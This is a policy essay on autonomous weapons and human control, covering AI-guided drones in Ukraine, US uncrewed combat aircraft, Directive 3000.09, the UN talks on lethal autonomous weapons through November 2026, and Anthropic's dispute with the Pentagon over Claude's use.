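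That may already be happening over Kyiv. A Financial Times report from December 2026, summarized in Ukrainian by Vlasti.net, describes growing Russian use of drones that detect targets with AI. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said that the usual program makes a jammed drone keep looking for a target until its fuel runs out, while another makes it strike wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) adds his warning that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. Jamming may therefore endanger other buildings even if it saves the one Russia aimed at.

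On December 3, a jet-powered drone hit a shopping center in a residential district of Kyiv and killed at least four people. It is not yet clear whether software picked the building, because a drone that had lost its way or one that a person was steering over a mesh network could also have hit it. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the drones that hit Kyiv the day before had autonomous guidance, but that term covers navigation as well as the choice of a target.

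In 2021, United Nations experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but they did not establish that any had killed someone that way. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In August 2026 she called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone had killed civilians.

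### What has held back the next step

The history of cruise missiles suggests that automatic steering does not necessarily lead to automatic choice of targets. Molfar notes that American Tomahawks already navigated in the 1980s by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, while planners still chose each target. The Russian Kh-101 cruise missile navigates in a similar way, using a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 1980s Intel processor.

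Recognition hardware has become cheap. Computers the size of a credit card can now navigate by camera or hold a lock on a target, and the more expensive Jetson Orin can also detect and classify objects. Molfar writes that once a drone has such a computer, there is no technical obstacle to removing the operator's confirmation.

In Ukraine, policy and practice have diverged. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as possible but left the decision to attack to people. In December 2024, they had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely. By July 2026, Fedorov was saying that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Ukraine says Russia had been testing its own over Zaporizhzhia since May. Both armies went from automatic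 steering to trials of automatic target selection in less than two years, much faster than anything in SAGE's history.

These are still trials. Meduza writes that both sides use machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer known as Jack told Euromaidan Press that what exists is "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. Valle writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

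Misidentification is one reason for that. The software still has trouble with bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets, and both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Near the front, a drone trained to attack a certain kind of tank could easily find a friendly one. The test sites fit this explanation, since Russia has no troops in the city of Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine has few if any in Crimea, but neither government has given this as its reason.

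Cost is a weaker restraint. A few hundred dollars adds a lot to the price of a small single-use drone, but little to that of a long-range one. Molfar argues that low prices also make errors tolerable, because an army with enough drones can accept software that is wrong a quarter of the time. If Russia launched 1,000 such drones, 250 would attack the wrong thing. An attacker can accept this only if it doesn't care what those 250 hit, and an army firing into an enemy city has less reason to care than one firing near its own trenches.

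### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing larger uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time, over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target existed only as digital data.

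The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible because a person can authorize a shot and leave the firing sequence to the aircraft. Similarly, in most modes, pulling the trigger of an F-106 only allowed the computer to fire when ready.

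How much the operator decides will depend on how wide the parameters are. If the operator permits fire at one identified aircraft within the next minute, a person has chosen the target. Permission to fire at anything hostile in a large area over the next hour would also come from a person, but it would leave most of the choice to the software. The July test showed that the aircraft could carry out an order to fire, but because the target was simulated, it could not show how well an operator would judge a real one.

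Flying the aircraft is already largely automatic. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in a test of a competing model, the YFQ-42A, software controlled the aircraft for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands. The Air Force says the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but this depends on a working link. If an enemy jams the link, the aircraft can either hold its fire or act on permission the operator gave before the link failed.

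## 2012 to 2026: rules meant to keep people in control of weapons

SAGE's builders had to satisfy strict rules about nuclear weapons, but no rule limited how much of an attack a machine could carry out. They left identification and commitment to officers because officers did both better than the computers of the day. Since 2012, governments have been writing and negotiating rules that would keep people in control even if machines improved. Much of the wording comes from the Pentagon and from a small British campaign group.

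### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed amount of judgment suits every weapon. It argued that people can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

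How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on who selects its targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this approval. The directive also exempts supervised weapons such as Phalanx that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, including weapons that may give an operator six seconds to object.

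In April 2013, the British group Article 36 proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would stay under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control they meant. In later papers, the group started from the premise that any acceptable definition had to exclude two cases it expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that attacks with no human control at all, and an operator who presses a button whenever a computer signals to fire.

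The standards differ mainly in Article 36's words "individual attacks". Under the directive, one person's judgment can cover a whole operation, while Article 36 wants someone to judge each attack. Article 36's wording still leaves room for argument, because a single attack in the legal sense can involve many shots at many objects.

Others have since offered their own definitions of meaningful control. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on two earlier reviews, find that most definitions share four elements: operators with training and clear information, the means and time for them to intervene, a predictable and reliable weapon, and someone accountable for the weapon from design to disposal. In 2015, Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz proposed a looser definition. It requires an informed, conscious decision by a person who knows enough to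 judge whether the attack is lawful, plus a tested weapon and a trained operator. It does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven moved further from direct control by an operator, arguing that a system is under control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions trace back to a person who understands it.

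### One fighter and one missile

Suppose a SAGE crew sends an F-106 after one bomber and a Bomarc after another. Under the directive, both attacks are semi-autonomous at most, because an officer selected each target. The directive lets a missile like the Bomarc find its target with its own seeker only if crews use tactics likely to leave only the selected target within the seeker's reach when it switches on. A lone bomber far out over the Atlantic meets that condition, but a bomber with an airliner a few miles away may not.

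The two differ more under Article 36's standard. An F-106 pilot could question the target and break off at any moment before pulling the trigger. A Bomarc crew could redirect its missile for a few minutes but had no proven way to call off the attack. The later version took about 15 minutes to fly its full range of 400 miles. An airliner flying at 540 miles per hour covers more than 130 miles in that time, so it might not have been anywhere near the bomber when the officer ordered the launch.

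Gunners cannot call back an artillery shell either, yet few people would say they lack control of their guns. But a shell lands within a minute or two near where the gun was aimed, whereas a Bomarc searched for an object at the end of a long flight. The longer the flight and the larger the area the seeker can search, the less the officer's decision to launch determines what the weapon hits.

| Standard | F-106 with a pilot | Bomarc |
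|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Passes, because an officer selected the target | Passes if the seeker is likely to meet only the selected aircraft |
| Article 36 | Passes, because the pilot can break off | Doubtful, because the crew had no proven way to call off the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the pilot knows enough about the target | Fails in 1959, when about one ready missile in ten would have reached its target |

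The fighter more easily meets the requirement that a person be able to intervene than the requirement that the person understand the target. At night or in cloud, an F-106 pilot knew little about the target beyond what the radar showed and what the direction center had told him.

### Thirteen years of UN talks

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which a formal group of government experts took over. By December 2025 the group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the American language of appropriate judgment with the campaigners' word "control",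 but leaves out "meaningful".

The draft was more specific about how to achieve such control. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of its attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. People should be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy or neutralize itself. Since the "and/or" allows self-destruction alone to be enough, the early Bomarc might have met this last requirement. It had a device that destroyed an armed missile when it came down too low, even if no crew could have set the device off.

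Campaigners considered this too weak. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an outright ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, adding that the substance mattered more than the term. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that one delegation asked for much the same ban. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

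States removed those words within weeks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, and Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts. The report affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions design and development or ethics, and it covers only the law of armed conflict, not international law in general. Word order also mattered, because "control and human judgment" does not strictly require the control to be human. In the last week, Human Rights Watch urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but Türkiye's delegate still used the looser phrase on the final day, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a campaigners' event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

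The chair explained on the same day that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack pick a specific group of targets themselves, such as one formation, but inside it if they give the system a class of targets and let it find examples. A Bomarc that could only chase a track chosen by an officer would therefore fall outside. If the Air Force had built in the planned patrol mode, in which missiles searched an area for bombers nobody had picked out, the missile would seem to fall inside even when the crew didn't use that mode. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on what the weapon's makers and users intend it to attack.

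Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under Russia's approach, the requirement adds little to what a government already chooses to do.

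The review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Roughly 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. Any of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. After an all-night session that ended on November 21, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

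Press accounts of the deal differ. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes two more years of discussion, while The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) cites the conference chair as saying that states would start drafting an instrument. Both are defensible readings of "elaborate". As of December 2026, no treaty sets a specific standard of human control, though the general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons as it does to any other.

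### Washington in 2026

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still in force in the summer of 2026, but people disagreed about its central terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) traces the problem to the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" and favors an update over an overhaul. A weapon's classification can depend on what counts as its target. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was semi-autonomous if its target was the gas station, but autonomous if its target was a particular propane tank.

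In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the American standard more precise in its draft of the annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarizes the provisions, which would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The weapon would have to record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, the kind of data that Bode and Watts lacked when they studied air defense.

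These requirements come much closer to meaningful human control than the directive does. A Bomarc without an abort command would probably fail them, as would a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its link. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and it assigned the weapons checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

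The provisions would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. SAGE's officers would have kept the launch decision under such a rule. The drafters probably did not consider whether Bomarc's proximity fuze counted as deciding to detonate the warhead.

A committee draft becomes law only after both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. The bill also called for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon acted on this before Congress did. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). According to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026), the Pentagon plans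 to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1.

A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo describes a plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and notes that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if no legislation came. Congress had evidently not settled the matter by then. The command's mission, as the memo describes it, is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly. The mission does not mention human judgment, but this proves little because Directive 3000.09 would bind the new command like any other. However, the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

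### Anthropic's contract

A supplier's terms of use can also restrict how a military uses AI. Anthropic, whose model Claude is used in the targeting system Maven, did not allow the Pentagon to use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the relationship.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on February 26, 2026. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

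Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the request to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes common sense and said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court in March.

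By their own accounts, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted Claude to run a weapon without people at that time. They disagreed about who should have the power to rule it out. The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how its forces fight, and that a commander cannot depend on software whose supplier may object to a mission. Anthropic had a reasonable point too, because a manufacturer often knows best what its product cannot do safely. The phrase "lawful purposes" would also have allowed more than Parnell's statement suggests, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. A future secretary could have approved one without breaking the contract.

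A company's refusal has limited effect when other suppliers are available, as Palantir was when Google left Project Maven. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. That principle is weaker than requiring a human to decide to attack, because a person can be responsible for a weapon that selected its own target.

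### The case for a treaty

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they could do so without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and software would have to recognize this from movements and surroundings that vary endlessly. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives.

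Austria's delegate added in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Speed is another reason for a treaty, because an army that keeps a person involved in each attack may lose to a faster one that does not. Even governments that prefer human control therefore have reason to drop it unless their rivals accept the same limit.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. The law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. According to the chair of the UN talks, other states answer that this law places duties on states and people, not machines, so it may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does.

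Verification is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters. A switch or a software update can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, and an inspector could not tell from the weapon how its crew had used it. The records the Senate committee wants weapons to store would help, but few armies would show them to a rival.

A treaty might also leave out the countries that matter most. Some observers want to negotiate one outside the UN framework so that no single state could block it. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban still led most countries to give up the mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

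A treaty on the terms now under discussion would also not cover some of the cases that campaigners cite. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions reports of harm to civilians from military AI in Iran and Gaza. In both places, software proposed targets and people ordered the strikes. A definition limited to weapons that attack by themselves would exclude that software, so a rule against autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

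### Control through command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of giving subordinates a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, then letting them decide how to carry out the task. A machine would work the same way, within its commander's intent. The commander would be responsible for giving the machine a suitable mission and would no longer supervise each action.

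Hepworth and colleagues' argument is strongest where an enemy is jamming the radio. A rule that requires someone to be able to intervene throughout an attack depends on a link that the enemy is trying to cut, as Ukraine's drone pilots have experienced. A machine with clear limits can carry on without the link. They also see a contradiction in building autonomous machines to act faster than people and then making them wait for people. They argue that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to someone deploying the weapon.

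The researcher Kate Devitt made an earlier proposal under the same name in 2023, modeled on the advance directives patients write to tell doctors what to do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would write down in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, including after it loses contact.

The comparison with a human subordinate is also the argument's main weakness. Mission command works because a lieutenant understands what the order is for, can see when events have made it senseless, and can be punished for a crime. Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this. In their table, mutual trust does not apply to machines, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some contexts. Eisenhower's advance permission for nuclear air defense also allowed command without contact, but the officers who received it still had to judge whether a particular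 track was hostile.

Hepworth and colleagues also overstate how strict their opponents' position usually is. They define meaningful control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, while the UN draft of December 2025 relied heavily on limits set before the attack, which a good commander would set anyway. In practice, the two sides disagree about how wide those limits can be. Most people on both sides would accept an order to destroy one identified radar within ten minutes, but few supporters of human control would accept an order to destroy enemy vehicles in a province for a week.

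### When the person adds nothing

A more radical view is that a person in the loop can be useless or even do harm. Hawley's experience with Patriot's poorly trained crews suggests that a person can be useless, and the need to stop ballistic missiles in time suggests that waiting for a person can do harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and do not need to shoot first to save themselves. At the September meeting, Russia similarly claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

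The person may also serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs responsibility for a system he or she barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F-18 may be an example.

None of this shows that removing the person would be safer. The crew of the *Sides* was right to hold its fire in 1988. An unsupervised Patriot battery with its launchers ready would still have fired at the false track in 2003. Armies can also give supervisors better displays and more practice. Arkin's argument depends on machines performing better than soldiers in real combat, and nobody has published evidence of that for weapons that choose their own targets on the ground.

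The case for removing the person is therefore stronger for missile defense than for strikes on buildings, which can usually wait for another check.

### Whether the rules have changed any weapons

Directive 3000.09 has had the longest time to take effect, but the Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons it has rejected or altered. The Air Force promises that a human operator will decide on every weapon release by its uncrewed combat aircraft, as one would expect if the directive worked. But the directive would have allowed an autonomous version with senior approval, and the Air Force may have chosen human control because it distrusted the technology.

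The UN talks have had little visible effect on the battlefield. Russia joined the consensus on human control on September 4, two months after the attack in Zaporizhzhia. By Ukrainian accounts, it was still developing drones that choose their own targets at the time. Ukraine was also testing such systems. Supporters can answer that nobody has yet agreed to a binding rule, so it is too early to say that one would fail.

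The clearest case of a rule changing a weapon comes from SAGE. Before the later Bomarc could carry nuclear warheads, Earnest's team had to satisfy a government board about the risk of accidental and unauthorized launches, and engineers changed the equipment because of faults the team found. The board could withhold its approval, and the requirement was specific enough for engineers to check whether the missile met it.

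Some rules on autonomy are specific in the same way. The 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not pick new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator. A tester can check this by cutting the link. The treaty under which states are negotiating also has a precedent from 1996, when they agreed that no more than one in 1,000 antipersonnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may still work after 120 days, a figure an engineer can design a mine to meet. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is much harder to design for, unless states also agree on how long a weapon may search, over what area, and how many times it may attack before someone has to decide again.
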